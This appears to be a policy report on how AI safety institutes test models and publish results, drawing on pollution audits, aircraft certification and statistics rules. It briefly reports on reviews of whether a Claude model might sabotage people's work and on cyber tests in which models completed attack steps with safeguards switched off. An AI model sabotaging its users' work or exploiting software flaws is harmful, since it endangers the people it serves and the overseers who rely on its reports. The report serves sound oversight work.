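The international network has practised working together in three joint exercises. The second, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network published the first results of the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025.

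The third exercise shows how institutes can split a test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore's institute, and one on cyberattacks, led by the UK institute. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

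For the strand on fraud and leaks, the members assembled 158 tasks, mostly from public collections, and translated them from English into eight languages. Kenya wrote ten new ones. Singapore ran the tests on two models and gave the other members guides for marking them. People and two other AI models then judged from the same records whether each agent had behaved safely, so that the members could see where the human and AI judgments differed. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

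Testing in different languages is probably the easiest work to divide, because few institutes have staff who speak both Kiswahili and Telugu. Even so, the members had to discuss which parts of the agents' software tools to translate. The exercise is good evidence that institutes can build and run a test together. But it was also meant to improve methods, and Seah and colleagues do not name the models, so it is no evidence that one institute would accept another's verdict on a model about to launch. The US centre is not among the nine participants, although the United States belongs to the network.

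A foreign partner can protect an institute from its own ministers, because they can't order another country's scientists to drop a result. This protection fails when one government controls access to the models, as the White House showed in September 2026. A partner's findings also can't replace an institute's own when they rest on classified knowledge the partner may not share.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

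The best evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state recertified auditors every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone would have cost, so some auditors presumably skipped them.

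*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), reports an experiment with a different system. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
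- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time. The average price under the old system was 24,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

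Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old rules and found that those rules worked badly. For soot and dust, auditors reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, while the surprise checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors tended to report figures just under the limit, which would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in 29 percent of readings.

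The new rules made false reports of this kind about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So better firms joining the new system can't alone explain the improvement.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less solid than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11. The drop was mostly in water pollution and in the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so honest reports put those plants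 at the greatest risk.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI testing

Gujarat's auditors were all certified, so accreditation alone may not produce honest reports. A system that stopped plants from rewarding lenient reports or punishing harsh ones changed the auditors' behaviour. AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors can reward and punish them in the same way, however well qualified the auditors are.

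An AI safety institute could probably also repeat a sample of outside firms' tests with a small staff. The invented example in the previous section had 360 tests a year at 150 specialist hours each, enough work for 36 specialists. If outside firms ran all of them and the institute repeated a random fifth, the repeats would take 10,800 hours, or about seven specialists. The institute would need a few more to supervise the firms, but still far fewer than 36.

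The checks would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. An AI model can give different outputs for the same input, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, so a single test is weak evidence. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, and two honest testers each let it try ten times. There is a 45 percent chance that one tester sees a success and the other sees none. A checker who treated every such difference as cheating would punish many honest testers. Rerunning the test many more times, or checking the first tester's logs and set-up, would be fairer.

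AI testing also depends more on the tester's skill than pollution auditing does. A pollution auditor who follows the procedure gets roughly the right number, but an AI tester who does the same may miss an ability that a more inventive colleague would find. A bonus for agreeing with the checker might discourage that colleague, so an AI scheme should instead reward testers for finding something real that others missed.

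Random assignment also requires several testers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can test whether a model could help to build a biological weapon. Fewer still have staff with security clearances. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a complicated client's books. AI seems to be a similar case, because testers need time to learn how a developer's systems work. An institute could assign a tester to a developer for two or three years and then move it to another developer.

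Better reports might not make AI developers behave better, either. The regulator in Gujarat could have a plant's electricity cut off, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act. Neither the British nor the American body has a power like that, so an honest report would change what a developer does only if it embarrassed the developer, influenced its customers or led another regulator to act.

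### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA, the American air safety regulator, had left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees. By November 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades because it can't check every part of an aircraft itself. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that taking that work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

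The main design fault was that the people who acted for the regulator worked for the manufacturer. The FAA had previously appointed individual delegates who reported to it, but under the system it adopted for Boeing in 2009, Boeing chose the delegates and they reported to Boeing managers. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a House committee later obtained, 39 percent of the delegates who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

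The FAA was also poorly equipped to notice problems. Its Boeing office had about 45 people to oversee about 1,500 at the company. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the delegates and forbids managers to interfere with them. It also restricts delegation of critical features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

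An AI safety institute that relied on developers' own test results would depend on them as the FAA depended on Boeing, but without the FAA's power to refuse certification. The institute's own staff should run at least the first tests of any new kind of ability. It can hand over later tests once it knows what a bad result looks like.

### How a certifier missed the PIP implants

Moving the tester outside the company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants for about 300,000 women worldwide. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing organisation, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997 and visited regularly without discovering this.

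EU law let medical device manufacturers choose and pay a private certifier from a government-approved list. But the rules on what the certifier had to check were the more serious fault in this case. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's procedures and documents and announced its visits in advance, so employees had time to hide the industrial gel. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the implants it sold.

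French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples.

The equivalent in AI would be an auditor who reads a developer's safety policy, interviews its managers and confirms that they follow it, but never tests the model. The White House accord may well lead to some audits of this kind, because it asks auditors to assess internal controls. Even an auditor who tests the model may not notice if the developer supplies one version for the audit and sells another. To check, the auditor could buy access as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer, and repeat some of the tests.

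### An American clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would bring some of the Gujarat rules to AI. The Washington think tank published it on September 28, 2026, the day before the White House accord. A federal clearinghouse would accredit and oversee auditing firms, and a fee on developers would help pay for them. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to developers, so a company could not choose its own.

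The fee would be opt-in, which is a weakness because the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. A voluntary scheme could still work if large customers or insurers accepted no other audit. Otherwise Congress would have to make participation compulsory. Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with its own programme of evaluations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would make it harder for developers to avoid testing.

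Part of the case for the federation is that Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have weakened independent agencies, so private auditors would do the testing and government would only supervise them. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and a President could probably dismiss its head. A hostile administration might be able to influence the results without changing any reports if it could decide which auditors were accredited and which got the difficult assignments.

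Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would put an independent non-profit in charge of the pooled money instead. The non-profit would set criteria for assessors, such as experience in attacking AI systems to find faults and good security of their own. This would make the fund more independent of the President but less independent of the companies that pay into it, which would also have a say in the criteria.

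At least one developer accepts much of the principle. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic has called for qualified independent evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so it has reason to welcome such statements. A company that supports the principle may still dislike a particular bill.

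### A British market for AI testing

The British government treated outside testing as an industry to develop. In September 2025 it published a roadmap for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and vouching for them. The roadmap first proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people in the profession. It also included an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite estimates that the industry already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that with the right help it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year.

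In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the UK institute should support this market. It would maintain Inspect, its free testing software, as a common standard, making it cheaper to start a testing firm. It would also help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, such as power networks. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would certify firms that met them, giving the government a list of suppliers it could trust.

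Using UKAS is a sensible part of the plan. It is a non-profit company that the government has appointed as the national accreditation body, and it already assesses laboratories in many other fields. The institute would help to write the requirements and UKAS would apply them, so neither ministers nor the institute's director could quietly drop a firm from the list. But UKAS could not start straight away, because accreditation means checking a laboratory against an agreed standard, and many AI risks don't have one yet. Standards written for the models of 2026 would also need frequent revision.

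The larger difficulty is a conflict of interest. If the institute helped British firms win contracts, it might hesitate to report that one had missed a serious danger. The government would also have to widen the institute's remit, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge, and the institute's specialists have little time to spare. Another part of government could promote the industry while the institute kept to writing tests and repeating a sample of the firms' work.

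### Whether many testers are harder to silence

A government needs only one instruction to stop a single institute from reporting a result. If a dozen organisations in several countries have tested the same model, the government would have to get all of them to stay silent, and at least one would probably refuse.

Recent American experience partly supports this, since some private law firms resisted government pressure while others gave in. In 2025 President Trump issued orders threatening several large firms' government work and access to federal buildings. Nine firms made deals with the administration, some before any order had named them. Four others sued, and federal judges ruled for all four that year.

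Testing firms might be less able than law firms to resist pressure, because there are fewer of them and they rely more on government and developers. A law firm can take on another client, but a tester can't work without access to models. Governments also control security clearances, many large contracts and perhaps accreditation. The White House's request to withhold models from the UK institute could have covered every private tester too.

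Having many testers also makes it easier for developers to find a lenient one. Suppose each tester has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain danger, and a developer hires three. If the developer can choose which report to publish, the chance that it has at least one clean report is 49 percent. If all three reports must be published, the chance that every tester missed the danger is 0.8 percent. Three testers therefore protect the public much better than one if every report must be published, and much worse if the developer can choose.

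The 0.8 percent figure is optimistic because it assumes the testers' mistakes are unrelated. If all three use the same software and public tasks, they may all miss the same thing. An institute could reduce this risk by asking at least one of them to design its own test.

A firm that loses customers by being strict will also be under pressure to relax, so shopping for lenient testers can lower standards even at firms that started out careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a clean report from an accredited firm might help a developer defend itself in court or fend off a stricter law.

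Many testers can therefore resist political pressure only if somebody other than the developer assigns them and no single official can withdraw their money or access. Developers should also have to register each test with the institute before it starts, so that they can't discard a bad result and try another firm.

The institute would still need its own testers so that it could repeat a test if outside firms disagreed about a model a week before its launch. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the federal government support independent auditors but also build its own capacity to run evaluations as a backstop.

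## Who decides what is published

The public learns only what somebody agrees to publish, however many testers examine a model. Four kinds of reader usually see an institute's report before publication. Each may have a good reason to ask for changes but could misuse that reason to hide something.

| Reader | Good reason to ask for a change | How the reader could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The report contains errors or trade secrets | Calling an embarrassing result a trade secret |
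| Security agencies | The report would help an attacker or expose a secret source | Classifying the whole report because of one paragraph |
| Host department | The report gets the law or another department's work wrong | Asking for new drafts until the model is out of date |
| Minister's office | The minister needs time to prepare a response | Holding the report until after a vote or a trade deal |

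### Telling redaction from suppression

The first test of a legitimate redaction is whether it protects people from harm. Removing the method a model used to break into a network protects the network's owners, while removing the fact that it broke in mostly protects someone's reputation. A legitimate redaction also lasts only as long as the danger does. Instructions for making a toxin may have to stay secret permanently, but a software flaw needs secrecy only until users have installed a fix. The person who approves the redaction should have nothing to gain from it.

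Reviews of AI companies show how an outside body can report on material that the public cannot see. Anthropic gave METR, a Californian testing non-profit, an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR's published review (2026) discusses what the company cut from the public version. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and it tried to mark every place where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers could not see. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than having to trust the company.

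METR has also redacted its own work. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato said on its behalf that it had removed some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

However, a tester that depends on companies' goodwill may also withhold information that isn't secret. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer choosing a model would want them. METR stood by its conclusions but asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

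Without standards for redaction, outsiders can't settle a dispute about it. At a hearing transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have been protecting trade secrets or its image, and only someone who has read both versions could tell which.

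### The American halt of June 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which created the voluntary process for testing models before release, also called for a classified process to measure their hacking abilities. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, pointed out in a letter that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. A company might therefore have to wait for the agency's permission to learn what the government found in the company's model.

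A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of them. The instruction came amid worry that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing and sharing results inside government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

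ABC News's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), issued under the centre's previous name, is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17. A joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed on July 23. NIST's list of the centre's work also includes a later report on GLM-5.3 and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

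All three of those models are Chinese. NIST's list includes only one test of an American model, done jointly with the UK institute in 2024, before the centre was renamed. So the halt seems to have applied mainly to American models, and it may have blocked planned reports more than it interrupted a regular series.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example of selective publication. It compares the Chinese model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which its text does not name. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The American models achieved the most dangerous outcome, the ability to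 run any code, 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Because the American models are not named, readers cannot tell which company should be fixing its safeguards.

Security could be a reason to treat the two countries' models differently. An American developer can quietly fix a closed model before criminals learn of a weakness, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its users need a warning. That would justify delaying a report by a few weeks or leaving out some details, but not stopping a whole class of reports with no public end date. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, but ABC News was still reporting the halt in November, so the need to implement the order had become a weaker explanation for it.

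### What Congress asked

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on June 26, earlier than the August date ABC News gives for Congress's questions. He agreed that the security agencies should help test models, and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

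On August 3, five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) asked six senior officials what standards the administration uses when it restricts access to a model. They also asked how it records the changes it informally asks companies to make. Their letter did not mention the halt in publishing.

Khanna did so ten days later, when he asked the Commerce Secretary for the specific reason the centre's reports had been blocked. He also complained that, according to press reports, the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study these and publish the results "as appropriate", which lets officials decide whether to publish. Khanna asked for a reply by September 1, but neither his letter nor Budd's seems to have received a public answer.

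The testing rules were secret too. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents. The refusal came from Cairncross's office, which had also reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the UK institute. That office therefore had a say in who could test a model, what the public heard about the results and whether anyone could read the rules.

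### The British letter of November 2026

On November 29, 2026, the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, both officials in the Cabinet Office, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods had significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence showed these methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

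The next day, Burnham read two passages of the letter to a committee of senior MPs and promised to publish the rest that afternoon. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he had asked the AI Security Institute to publish the letter. Both the institute and his office put it online.

Publishing the full text was useful even though Burnham had already quoted from it. The Reuters story *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, attributes the statement that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter. In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment between the two passages he quoted. If ministers only summarise an institute's findings, even careful reporters can confuse a finding with the minister's view of it.

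The episode is good evidence that the directors could be frank with the Prime Minister, but much weaker evidence that they could have been frank with the public if he had objected. The letter supported what Burnham wanted to announce that day: a cabinet committee on AI, four principles for an international agreement, and Britain's plan to put AI at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would be a better test if the directors wrote a letter calling one of his own policies dangerous. The institute also has an incentive to issue warnings, since they may bring it more money and influence, though this is no reason to think the directors exaggerated.

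AISI ordinarily publishes a fair amount, and its April report named an American model, Claude Mythos Preview. But it did not publish an analysis of trends across its tests until two years after testing began. AISI also says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research aims. These decisions may well be sensible, but no statute specifies what the institute must publish or when.

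The institute's access to Parliament isn't guaranteed either. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute, and in September it complained to de Zoete that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The cause may have been confusion rather than reluctance, since Burnham broke up the institute's host department that July, but the committee still had no quick way to hear from the testers directly.

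### Publication rules elsewhere

Official statistics have the simplest protection, a release date announced in advance. In Britain, a code of practice gives statisticians, not ministers, control over the content and timing of each release. If the unemployment rate did not appear on the expected morning, journalists would quickly notice. A 2008 order limits most early access by ministers and officials to the 24 hours before release, and in 2017 the Office for National Statistics decided to stop giving ministers its figures early.

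Giving officials results even one evening early can cause trouble. American presidents receive the monthly job figures the night before release. In June 2018, about an hour before publication, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to seeing them, and traders correctly took this as a sign of good news. An AI safety institute's report could move a developer's share price in the same way, so the institute should keep a list of everyone who sees it early.

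An institute can't publish a calendar for the year because it doesn't know when models will arrive, but it can fix the interval between a test and its report. That interval should start when the test ends, whether or not a minister asks for a report. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's budget forecaster, shows the risk of relying on a minister's request. The law requires the office to publish its forecasts and lay them before Parliament, but the Chancellor largely chose when it made them. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that requires a forecast for any large enough tax or spending plan, even if the Treasury doesn't ask for one.

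An institute could base the format of its reports on American crash test results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and, as ABC News notes, shares the data with the public. It buys the cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturers' cooperation. It gives every manufacturer's cars the same test, names the manufacturer, and publishes star ratings that must be printed on the window stickers of new cars. An institute could test released AI models in the same way by buying access as a customer, and could rate the abilities of American and Chinese models on the same scale. A standard format makes missing results easy to spot, though a few stars can't describe everything a model might do.

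Scientific integrity policies protect researchers more than they protect reports. Many US agencies have rules that forbid officials to suppress or alter scientific findings for political reasons. In 2019, President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters publicly corrected him. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is part of the Commerce Department like the US centre, then issued an unsigned statement that sided with the President. An inquiry found in 2020 that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its scientific integrity policy.

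Jacobs kept the job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him to lead NOAA. The policy produced an honest account of what had happened, but nine months late and with no penalty. It also depended on the government's consent. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to withdraw the Biden administration's changes to such policies and to put a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. A rule that officials can enforce before publication would be more useful than an inquiry afterwards.

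### An example rule

These precedents could be combined into a short rule for an AI safety institute:

- The institute announces the publication date when testing ends. The date is 30 days later.
- Within ten working days of the end of testing, it sends the full report to the government and the developer at the same time. They have five working days to ask for redactions.
- They may ask on four grounds only: details that would help someone to do serious harm, classified information, trade secrets and personal data.
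- If the institute disagrees, a reviewer outside the host department has five working days to decide. A disputed passage stays out in the meantime, but the rest of the public summary appears on time.
- The summary marks each redaction and gives its ground. The redaction ends after 90 days unless the reviewer renews it.

The deadline is realistic. The UK institute's Zero Energy report would have met it easily, and the report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model. But if an institute tested 20 models a year in three versions each and summarized every version, it would have to write 60 summaries, more than one a week. One standard summary per model would cut this to 20, and the reviewer would see only the disputes.

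The reviewer needs both security clearance and independence from the department. Britain already has senior judges who approve surveillance warrants in secret, so it is possible to have both. In the United States, the President could probably dismiss a reviewer in the executive branch, but Congress could at least ask the Government Accountability Office to inspect the redactions afterwards and report any misuse.

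### Testing the rule on a dangerous finding

Suppose the institute discovers that a new model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use. With the full report, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and the government's cyber agency can warn the software's maker. In the public summary, the institute says that the model can break into real systems unaided and describes how well the model's safeguards held, but leaves out the software's name and the method. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so the first redaction would last about as long as a repair usually takes. If hospitals were slow to install the fix, the reviewer could renew the redaction.

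Criminals could still learn from the summary which model to try. If the model is closed, its developer will have had about two weeks to act by the time the summary is published. Criminals can run their own tests on an open-weight model, so withholding the summary would mainly keep the hospitals from preparing.

A weakness of the rule is that an intelligence agency could classify the software flaw in this case before the software's maker heard about it. Agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret in order to use them. The rule should therefore let the institute warn the maker directly, as soon as it finds the flaw. The reviewer should also ask whether secrecy protects the software's users or only the agency's ability to exploit the flaw.

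### Testing the rule on an awkward finding

Suppose ministers have announced that a company's model will handle benefit claims, and the institute finds that users can trick it into revealing other claimants' details. The minister would prefer that the institute publish nothing until the contract is under way. Officials could ask the institute to withhold how the trick works but not the conclusion, because embarrassment is not one of the four grounds for withholding. The minister would get about two weeks' notice, enough to postpone the launch or prepare an answer. An election would not change the publication date, which also protects the institute from accusations that it timed the report to hurt someone.

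A minister who wanted to stop the report would have to act earlier, for example by repeatedly asking for more tests so that testing never ends and the 30 days never begin. To prevent this, the institute could register a planned end date with the reviewer before each test and explain any extension. The rule offers no protection if a minister tells the institute not to test the benefits model at all.

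Staff might also soften a summary themselves to avoid a quarrel with the people who fund them, and someone reviewing only the redactions would not notice. Publishing the full report two years later, except for anything that still had to stay secret, would let outsiders compare it with the summary. That would be too late to help the claimants, but the people writing the summary would know that somebody was going to check it.

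## Whether formal protections produce independence in practice

Political scientists have studied for decades whether formal independence leads to actual independence, first in central banks and then in regulators. AI safety institutes are too few and too new to study this way, so the closest evidence comes from regulators.

### Gilardi's index of formal independence

The Swiss political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries. His index has 21 items in five groups:

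- **Head:** length of term, who appoints, grounds for dismissal, other government posts, reappointment, and whether the law requires the head to be independent.
- **Board:** the same six items for its members.
- **Relations with government and parliament:** whether the law states that the body is independent, what it owes to each of them, and who can overturn its decisions.
- **Finance and organisation:** where the money comes from, who controls it, and who decides on structure and staff.
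- **Competences:** whether the body regulates its sector alone or shares the task.

Each item scores between 0 and 1. For example, a term of more than eight years gets 1, a five-year term gets 0.6, and no fixed term gets 0. Gilardi averages the items in each group and then averages the five groups, so the single item on competences counts for as much as all six items on the agency head combined.

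The last group, competences, needs adapting because an AI safety institute doesn't regulate anything and would get 0 however well the law protected it. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop) also treats the extent of a body's powers as separate from its independence. For an institute, the item can instead cover who decides what to test and what to publish. On Gilardi's scale, the institute gets 1 for deciding alone, 0.75 for sharing the decision with another independent body, 0.5 for sharing it with parliament, 0.25 for sharing it with government, and 0 if it can only advise. Similarly, the item on overturning decisions can cover changing the institute's findings.

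### Scores for three designs

The table applies the adapted index to the UK institute, the US centre and an invented statutory institute. The invented institute's head serves a single seven-year term, and Parliament sets the institute's budget several years ahead. Ministers need a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint the head and the board, and can dismiss them only for reasons unrelated to policy. An outside reviewer settles disputes over redactions. A question mark means the score is uncertain.

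| Item | UK institute | US centre | Statutory institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: term | 0.00? | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Head: who appoints | 0.00? | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Head: dismissal | 0.33? | 0.00? | 0.67 |
| Head: other government posts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Head: reappointment | 0.00? | 0.00? | 1.00 |
| Head: independence required | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Head: average** | **0.06** | **0.00** | **0.87** |
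| Board: term | 0.00? | 0.00? | 0.60 |
| Board: who appoints | 0.00? | 0.00? | 0.75 |
| Board: dismissal | 0.00? | 0.00? | 0.67 |
| Board: other government posts | 0.00? | 0.00? | 0.50 |
| Board: reappointment | 0.00? | 0.00? | 0.50 |
| Board: independence required | 0.00? | 0.00? | 1.00 |
| **Board: average** | **0.00** | **0.00** | **0.67** |
| Relations: independence stated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
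| Relations: duties to government | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Relations: duties to parliament | 1.00? | 1.00? | 0.67 |
| Relations: who can change findings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| **Relations: average** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| Finance: source of money | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Finance: control of budget | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Finance: internal structure | 0.50? | 0.50? | 1.00 |
| Finance: staff | 0.50? | 0.50? | 0.50 |
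| **Finance: average** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.46** |
| **Competences: tests and publication** | **0.00?** | **0.00?** | **0.75** |
| **Total** | **0.11** | **0.10** | **0.70** |

Neither existing body seems to have a board with power over its work, so both get 0 for that group of items. Scoring every uncertain item in their favour would raise each total to only about 0.2, and scoring them all against them would lower both to 0. Gilardi would probably give the UK's AI Security Institute 0 without scoring individual items, because he does so whenever a ministry does the job itself, and the institute describes itself as a directorate of its department.

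The index gives the two bodies full marks on duties to parliament only because they have no such duties of their own. This is a flaw, since a body with no direct route to legislators lacks a possible ally. Hanretty and Koop dropped the item from their version of the index.

The British and American scores are almost the same, so the written rules can't explain why the US centre had three heads in four months and a halt to some of its reports in 2026, while the UK institute went on publishing.

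The invented statutory institute scores 0.70, well above the average of 0.41 for Gilardi's 106 cases, which include 23 zeros and a high of 0.83. An earlier article, *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi 2002), gave 0.74 to Britain's telecoms regulator and 0.41 to its Food Standards Agency. The Medicines Control Agency also got 0.70, and the government merged it into a new agency in 2003. The merger wasn't a punishment, but the agency's formal protections didn't prevent it.

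The index also gives no credit for a multi-year budget, and it gives full marks for being funded by industry fees, which would make an AI safety institute depend on developers. Another weakness is that it weights every item equally. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, used data on 175 regulators worldwide to estimate which items best distinguish independent bodies from dependent ones. In their estimates, whether the head may hold other government posts matters more than ten times as much as the source of funding. The acting head of the US centre also runs NIST, which is a bad sign for the centre's independence.

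### Turnover among the heads of regulators

Hanretty and Koop measured independence in practice by tracing the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in the same 17 countries. They looked for two signs of interference. The first was a new chief executive arriving within six months of a change of government, which happened 9 percent of the time on average. The second was turnover, calculated as 1 divided by the average number of years that chief executives stayed. It averaged 0.19, equivalent to a stay of just over five years.

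They combined these signs into one measure of actual independence and compared it with their version of Gilardi's index. They adjusted for differences between countries, including the rule of law and the number of "veto players", whose agreement a government needs before it can act.

Regulators with stronger formal protection were modestly more independent in practice. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. A similar improvement in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with an increase about twice as large.

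The result is also fragile. Without the adjustments, the correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03. Counting new heads who arrive within nine or twelve months, instead of six, makes the effect of formal independence statistically insignificant.

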